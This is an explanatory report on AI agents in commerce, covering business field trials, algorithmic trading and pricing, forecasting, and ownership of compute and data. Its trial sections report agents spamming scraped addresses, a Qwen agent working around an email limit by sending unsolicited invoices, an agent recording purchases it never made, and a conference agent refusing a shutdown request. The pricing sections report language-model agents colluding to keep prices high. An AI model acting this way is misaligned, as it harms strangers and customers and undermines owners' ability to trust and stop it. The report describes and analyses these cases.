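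In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described how the company then repeated the test with seven models. Each agent got $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address, a system for taking payments and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together they attracted 11 genuine visitors, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models.

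Model costs were about $5.60 an hour per agent, well below the $18 to $45 estimated earlier for an hour of a top model's time. This is partly because almost every agent chose to sit idle for most of the trial, and one paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents that did work hard caused trouble for other people. One, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, set up a CV-rewriting service, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them advertisements, up to three times a day according to one recipient. Another, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sold reviews of software projects. When its email provider limited its messages, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company would email anyone the agent billed. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had not ordered anything. These came to $12,350, and the Grok agent sent another $81 in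 invoices.

The Qwen agent considered whether sending an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run after recipients complained, and cancelled every invoice. If the invoices had stood and recipients had paid a twentieth of the amount Qwen billed, the agent would have collected over $600, twice its starting money. An agent that cannot find a willing customer could therefore still take money from people who pay bills without checking them, and its owner would probably be held responsible.

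Andon Labs ran a stricter and more current test, Make Me a Million-Bench, for 77 hours starting on 30 November. Three of the best available models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required each business to give easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

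| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It bought few advertisements and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Claude Fable 5.2 found real demand, mainly for same-day funeral programmes and for reports that builders need for energy permits. Andon Labs lists losses of $503 for the funeral business, the largest of all 15, and $134 for the permit reports.

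Fable's main weakness was turning interest into sales. Only 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, while the rate is typically about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra customers had spent as much as the others and cost nothing to serve, Fable's five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013.

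However, these figures leave out the cost of running the models. At Bottleneck Labs' rate of $5.60 an hour each, running five businesses for 77 hours would have added more than $2,000 in costs. The trial was also very short, and few human founders would expect a profit in the first three days, even with a good idea.

### Why the businesses failed

The location or product explains a good part of the losses at the café and the shop. Any manager would struggle to pay rent and wages from ten purchases a day, though when agents choose their own products, a bad choice counts as poor judgement. Andon Labs blames high rent and staff costs for the losses at both, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of one of its posts. The company expects the businesses to become profitable as models improve. A better model might notice sooner that a shop selling candles needs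 different stock, but it could not get out of a three-year lease.

The cost of running AI agents is likely to fall. If model prices keep dropping 13-fold a year, as they have recently, a café that now spends $60 a day on a model might spend $5 a day on an equally good one in a year, though an owner who keeps upgrading will save less. For businesses with staff and premises, rent and wages would remain the larger cost.

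Poor memory caused many of the stranger mistakes. An Andon Labs employee blamed the café's repeated orders on Gemini's limited context. Luna had its attendance policy in storage and found it as soon as someone told it to look. Another Andon Labs agent, which bought supplies for a Fortune magazine conference, lost track when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the event. Lichtenberg says the goods arrived just in time.

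Better models will probably remove many of these errors, and ordinary software can remove some now. A stock list would have shown thousands of gloves on the shelf, and a weekly reminder would have made Luna check its attendance rules. Switching the café to GPT-5.5 helped less than one might expect, since the new model counted the stock carefully but still forgot the buns.

AI agents' judgement has clearly improved since Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned down $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, and scores in the simulated vending business have risen over the same period. Agents still seem to be weak at selling to strangers, as Fable's conversion rate suggests. The Qwen agent's invoices were a different kind of failure, because it carried out its plan competently. A more capable model that was equally willing to bill strangers would do more damage, so preventing it depends on how developers train models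 and what limits owners set.

Deliberate manipulation hurt Project Vend most, since its customers enjoyed tricking it. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and according to Slashdot, they talked their machine into giving away its whole stock. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Newer agents have done better. A customer at Andon Market tried to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie and failed. At Fortune, about 25 journalists tried to trick the conference agent, which refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead.

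The conference agent also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and return control to a person. That refusal was reasonable, because a customer should not be able to close a shop by asking. An owner, though, needs a way to shut down an agent without its agreement. People who can make money by fooling an agent will also try harder than journalists doing it for fun.

None of these trials had a control in which a human manager ran the same café with the same money and location, so the losses cannot show how much worse the agents were than a person. New cafés run by people often lose money too. Publicity also makes the comparison harder, because it attracts curious visitors who would never come to an ordinary shop and people who want to see the agent fail. Most of the agents ran on models that others have since surpassed. Andon Labs was involved in nearly every trial except Bottleneck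 Labs' two. Andon Labs now offers the platform behind its experiments to other people, which gives it a commercial interest in agents that work.

The trials are better evidence of who held the money. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and employed its workers. Bottleneck Labs could stop an agent and cancel its invoices, and in Project Vend a person approved each purchase. AI systems cannot legally own a business, and none of these agents was free to keep its earnings for its own purposes. Any profit from the café would have gone to Andon Labs.

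### Agents that spend for ordinary users

In September 2026, Andon Labs began letting outsiders hand businesses to AI agents through a waiting list for its platform, Pion, which gives an agent email, a phone line, banking and a browser. According to technews, Andon Labs sees a risk of accidents if many autonomous businesses run with nobody watching, and wants strong automatic monitoring in place first.

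Far more people have access to agents that shop for them. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

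The most a Dot can spend depends on the accounts its user connects. A user who connects an account holding $200, with no overdraft, can lose at most $200, while a credit card with a $10,000 limit puts 50 times as much at risk. Unlike requiring approval for each purchase, a firm cap keeps working after the user starts approving purchases without checking them, but the agent can still waste money up to the cap.

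The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much people have delegated, since many users may never let an agent buy anything. If 10 million people each let an agent spend $50 a month, the total would be $6 billion a year. That would be tiny next to the more than $20 trillion that American consumers spend annually, but still thousands of times the money in all the field trials combined.

The $6 billion and the goods bought with it would belong to the users, but the company that supplies the agent would gain influence over where they shop. If it charged sellers a 5% commission, it would earn $300 million a year from these purchases. A shop that refused to pay might disappear from the agent's recommendations, even if its prices were lower.

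## Markets where software already trades and sets prices

Agents that shop for people are new, but software took over most share trading in the 2000s and has set many sellers' prices for years, so economists have had time to study who gained. These programs do far less than an agent that runs a café. They make one kind of decision repeatedly, much faster than a person could.

### How microseconds earn money

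On a stock exchange, firms called market makers post prices at which they will buy and sell a share. They earn the spread, the gap between the two prices, but can lose money if a posted price goes out of date before they cancel it.

1. The price of a related investment jumps in Chicago, and every firm watching can tell that the share is now worth about £10.05.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. Several other fast firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
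3. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.
4. If a buy order arrives first, the sale goes through and the cancellation fails.
5. The buyer sells the shares at £10.05 and makes £40, which the market maker has lost.

Trading firms can profit by acting on information before rivals who have the same information, which economists call latency arbitrage. To be first, they pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers. Market makers expect to lose some of the races to trade first, so they widen their spreads, and other investors bear the cost.

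Ordinary market data leave out messages that arrive too late, so they don't show the losers of a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange, with about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including every failed attempt to buy, sell or cancel. For an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it first.

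Races made up about 22% of trading in FTSE 100 shares. The top three firms won 55% of them, and the top six won 82%. The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. But these sums add up to about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to roughly $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's.

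The cost averages about £53 per £1 million of shares traded outside the races. A saver who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53p, while a fund that trades £10 billion a year pays about £530,000 a year. Aquilina and colleagues say households need not worry about this cost when planning for retirement, although it matters to large investors.

Investors also gained when computers replaced people on trading floors, because spreads narrowed and trading became clearly cheaper. Most of that improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Investors therefore seem to have gained much less from the later race for speed than from the initial switch to computers.

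### Auctions instead of races

In 2015, Budish and two other economists, Peter Cramton and John Shim, proposed a remedy called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, treat them as if they had arrived together, and complete every possible trade at a single price.

With an interval of a tenth of a second, the market maker in the example would have a twentieth of a second on average to cancel its offer, thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin. If it still failed to cancel, the fast firms would have to outbid each other for shares worth £10.05 instead of winning by being first, so the market maker would get nearly £10.05 for them. An advantage of five microseconds would help only if the news arrived in the last five microseconds of the interval, which would happen one time in 20,000.

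Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They note that the firms that profit from it have a strong incentive to keep the present system. Exchanges also have a reason to resist change, because they sell fast data feeds and space near their computers. Regulators have not agreed on what to do.

### High prices without an agreement

Software that sets prices can raise costs for customers in a different way. Many economists study this effect with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible next price, given each combination of recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and it corrects the table after every sales period.

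Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they could not communicate. When one undercut the others, its rivals cut their prices for a limited time and then gradually raised them again.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a market that shows why this pattern works. Four shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each, and 1,000 people consider buying every day. If every shop charges the competitive price of $1.33, each makes about $81 a day. If they all charge $2.05, as a single owner of all four would, each makes $201, and about 220 fewer people buy each day. One shop could then cut its price to $1.50 and make $342 a day, but only until the others react.

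| | Keep charging $2.05 | Undercut, then two days of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $201 | $342 |
| Day 2 | $201 | $81 |
| Day 3 | $201 | $81 |
| Total | $603 | $504 |

Undercutting is unprofitable if the other shops punish it by charging $1.33 for two days, but slightly profitable if they do so for only one day. Faster software makes high prices easier to maintain, because if the others reacted within an hour instead of a day, the shop that undercut them would gain only about $6 before the punishment began.

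Q-learning may be too slow for most shops. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a common test that treats the program as having finished learning once its preferred prices stay the same for 100,000 periods in a row. That would take 274 years at one price a day, or ten weeks at one price a minute. A firm could train the program in a simulation first, but the simulation might not match its real customers and rivals.

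Some of the high prices in these experiments may also be accidents of learning. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish rivals, yet they sometimes settle on high prices because they stop trying lower ones too soon. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) separates this "spurious" collusion from the kind that relies on punishment. The second kind survives better when sellers change their prices at different times, as long as each program can see its rival's price precisely. According to work the paper cites, more advanced programs may earn more than Q-learning without colluding. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that programs based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs.

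### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same title.

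Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To account for this, the team used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for software, and that decision should not depend on conditions at one station.

By this method, adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15%. A station with no local competitors gained nothing, although better forecasts of demand should have helped it too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. Adopters became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. An early draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station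 in a market had adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

The draft also implies that margins were about 8 cents a litre before adoption, so an increase of almost 40% would add about €1.50 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The exact figures are uncertain because the team had to guess who used the software, and the draft's estimates were much lower, at 9% for all adopters and 28% for two-station markets where both stations adopted. It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices, intentionally or not, rather than the programs learning to do so independently. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company broke the law. But the difference between markets where some stations adopted and markets where all did is hard to explain without weaker competition.

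### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without long training on the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4 control of competing firms for 300 periods. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit and could see past prices and its own sales, but could not message its rival. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

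The wording of the instructions made a large difference to prices and profits. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profit. The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits, although a lawyer would find no hint of collusion in its text.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the plans the agents wrote for themselves. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such a plan raises prices, but the agents wrote one so rarely that other causes probably mattered too. A later version of the paper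 reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Lee tested what happens when sellers use models from different companies. Four agents competed for 200 periods, in 11 combinations of small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers.

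Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Gemini started with the highest prices and tended to make mixed markets more collusive, while Claude tended to match its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one agent from each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept its prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. A seller could therefore pay for an agent that raises prices across the market while its competitors earn most of the extra profit.

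Other recent experiments have produced mixed evidence on how robust this kind of collusion is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found no lasting collusion when a language model faced a Q-learning program. But *How language model agents reshape price competition* found that some language-model agents can keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every sale, a setting in which Q-learning programs usually end up competing. All of these experiments are simulations with a few sellers and no new entrants. Nobody has yet measured how language-model pricing affects a real market, as Assad and colleagues did for petrol-pricing software.

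### Forecasting contests and trading

A language model could also give its owner an advantage through better judgement. Investors make money by predicting events better than the market does, and AI systems have recently become very good at prediction.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions on topics such as elections and wars. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, near the end of the summer contest, an AI was in first place, followed by two people, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to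 predict the future* (October 2026). With so few questions, one or two surprising events could have changed the order.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. Adding more AI systems made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so in this contest the quality of the systems mattered more than their number.

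In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding and argues that AI systems rely on market prices, so they overreact to news whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters for trading because a system that copies the market cannot beat it.

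Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law, and it sells for 60 cents. A forecaster who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain nothing by buying it, but one who correctly puts it at 65% expects to make 5 cents per contract, or $5,000 on 100,000 contracts, before fees. As more traders get equally good forecasts, they bid the price up to 65 cents and the profit disappears.

Good forecasts are likely to spread quickly. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Cheap AI forecasts would help small firms that can't afford such a team, while large investors would need better forecasts than everyone else has.

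Live trading contests have so far been too short to identify good traders. In Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in late 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than half its money. Luck could easily produce such differences. Suppose a skilled trader has an expected return of 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 40%. Over two weeks, its expected return is 0.4% and the standard deviation is about 8%, so it would lose money in 48% of contests of that length.

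Some founders of forecasting companies say their systems make money by trading. These claims are weak evidence because companies that lost money have little reason to say so, and successful ones have a reason to keep their methods secret.

### How rules divide the gains

The owners of the fastest or best-informed systems collected the profits in these markets, and the programs kept none. Rules partly determined how much the owners could keep. For example, current exchange rules let the fastest trading firms take money that would mostly stay with market makers and investors if exchanges held auctions at intervals instead.

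The rules on pricing also favour sellers. Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to raise prices, so a firm that independently adopts pricing software generally does nothing illegal, as Clark and Ershov explain. A case is easier to bring when many competitors use the same software supplier. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate.

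Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that keep prices high by punishing rivals' price cuts. Lawmakers in Congress, New York and California have proposed limits on pricing software, some close to outright bans. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) objects that such limits could also rule out programs that compete honestly. A shop that matches a rival's lower price within seconds may be punishing the rival or just trying to keep its customers.

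A written ban may not be enough to stop language models from colluding. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested two ways of stopping agents from dividing up a simulated market. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the agents not to collude did not. Owners could also find it harder to blame their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told antitrust lawyers in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

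## Who owns the computing power and the data

In the markets where software already trades, the profits went to the firms that owned the best systems. AI agents depend on chips in data centres, and a few companies own most of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google had about a quarter of the world total, Meta about a tenth, and the other three together a little over a third.

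No single owner of computing power has a share close to Nvidia's 98% share of data-centre graphics chips in 2024. A developer that has a dispute with one hyperscaler can try another if it has spare chips.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China's share is higher when measured by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Despite China's small share, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so they are not limited to those that Chinese companies own.

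### How Epoch AI counts chips

No hyperscaler publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips of each type they sold. It then converts each type into H100 equivalents by comparing the peak number of simple calculations per second. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Dividing the chips among owners is harder. Epoch AI assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, called TPUs and Trainium, to those companies, and everything Huawei makes to Chinese customers. Nvidia sells to many customers and does not say how much each one buys, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, and attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to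 Amazon and Google.

Epoch AI then compares the results with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was spending more on AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The method puts Google's computing power at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents in Nvidia chips and 3.7 million in TPUs. The total of about 5 million has a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.9 million, so Google's lead over the other owners is much more certain than the exact size of that lead.

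Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, so its estimate of China's share is probably too low. It also counts most chips when the maker records the sale, which can be months before they start running in a data centre. Peak speed is also only a rough guide to usefulness, because the capacity to run agents has recently grown much faster than raw computing power.

Chen (2026) reports in *Chart* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia received 26.8% of that spending, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters before. The growth of Google's chips, called TPUs, probably explains part of the decline. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the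 third quarter. That is a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

Some of Google's TPUs will have other owners. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, OpenAI said in October that it plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will rent them out. Sales like these give developers an alternative to Nvidia but make them more dependent on Google, a competitor.

### Owning chips and using them

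OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the chips available to the five largest American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | 90% range | Growth in 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
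| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1-fold | SpaceX |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how quickly companies install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would then be 38% or 51%, so probably under half, and OpenAI's would be 11% or 15%.

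The figure for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI worked out how many Nvidia chips that much power could run. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is almost the same. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity.

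Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's models and research use 46% of Google's working chips, with a plausible range from a third to two thirds. It had to guess how Google divides its chips. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half.

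Companies use much of the remaining compute for work that few people would call frontier AI. Meta probably uses roughly half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Google also uses its chips for advertising, search, maps and translation. Some of the rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for biology, robotics and video.

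Developers also spend a smaller share of their compute on customers than outsiders had guessed. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most went to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Inference Magazine had estimated the share spent on customers at roughly 60%.

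A developer that rents chips controls how they are used until the contract ends, but the owner decides who can rent them next and at what price, which can be high when chips are scarce. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it, $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre and part of another. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 graphics chips. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI assumes, Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60. Google's deal may be shorter or include other services, but the size of the gap suggests that owners of working chips could charge very high prices.

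SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, but its deal with Anthropic left its own AI division with around 1.1 million.

### Could two developers take most of the compute?

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, a developer's share of the world's compute would grow by a third each year:

share after *t* years = starting share × (4/3)^*t*.

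The table applies this to one developer that starts with 12%, about OpenAI's share, and to two developers that start with a combined 20%, which is Epoch AI's example.

| Years | One developer | Two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 21% | 36% |
| 3 | 28% | 47% |
| 4 | 38% | 63% |
| 5 | 51% | 84% |

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock cannot keep growing faster than new sales for long. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year while the two developers' grew fourfold, they would have 82% of the total after only three years.

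Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He thinks they will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, he expects that half to outperform everything installed before.

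However, the trend in the table has to stop by the sixth year, when the two developers' share would pass 100%, and it would probably stop earlier. In the fifth year, everyone else's compute would grow by only 28%, so Google and Meta would have to limit the growth of their lucrative advertising businesses while their rivals took nearly all the new chips. Google and Meta don't have to agree to that, since they own a third of the world's compute.

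Chip production would also have to speed up. Once a few developers used nearly all the compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

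*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier developers' growth. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the growth of OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. Computing power should grow somewhat faster than spending, because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar.

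### Memory, storage and electricity

AI data centres and phones need memory chips from the same factories. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 3 December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027.

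These forecasts worsened during the year. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to recover slightly in 2027. By August, memory costs had risen more than 300% in a year, and IDC (2026) expected them to keep rising until at least 2028.

The rise in the average price overstates how much more any one phone costs. If a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $800, the average is $450. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $800 although no price has changed. Phone makers have been dropping their cheapest models. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. People who can afford only a cheap phone therefore lose the most, and many of them will never have paid for AI.

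The shortage resembles Korinek's model, in which machines bid up the price of land that people also need. Unlike land, the supply of memory can grow, because manufacturers can build more factories. But while the shortage lasts, it favours buyers who can commit money years ahead. In June IDC (2026) described a widening gap between companies that have locked in supply and those that have not. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, puts Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion.

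Storage has become more expensive too. IDC reports that prices of data-centre solid-state drives have risen by 50% to 100%. The increase matters mostly to companies that keep very large archives, since a shop agent's invoices still fit on an ordinary disk.

Electricity limits where companies can put their chips and how soon they can switch them on. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, running at full power for a year, would use nearly 17 terawatt-hours, about as much as 1.6 million American homes. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would use up to 105 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of what the International Energy Agency estimates the world's data centres used in 2024 (*Energy and AI*, 2025).

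### Who holds the data

Data holdings are far less well measured than chips. Chip makers report their sales, but companies rarely disclose what data they hold, and there is no standard unit like the H100 for comparing a year of search queries with a million X-ray scans. Market shares would also mean less for data because it is non-rival, meaning that many companies can use the same data at once. The best anyone can do is list the main kinds of data and who controls them.

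| Data | Main holders | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI and records of agents' work | AI developers | Developers often train on consumers' conversations unless users opt out, but need permission from business customers |
| Search queries and clicks | Google | Private, apart from what courts and regulators make Google share |
| Company records | Banks, hospitals, shops and other firms | The firm decides who may use them |
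| News, books and forum posts | Publishers, authors and platforms | Paid licences, or copying that ends in a lawsuit |

Company records may be the most widely spread of these resources. A hospital that rents a model can keep its scans private and bargain over access to them, but a small clinic has too few scans to do the same.

Search is a clear case of one company holding far more data than its competitors. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in over 17 years, which is about 16 times as much in the same period. If search improved with data at the average rate Jones and Tonetti found for image recognition, 16 times as much data would mean about 20% fewer errors.

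Google's advantage is probably larger for unusual searches. The ruling cites a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. Both companies know which page people want when they search for "weather", but a search for a rare engine part may have appeared only on Google.

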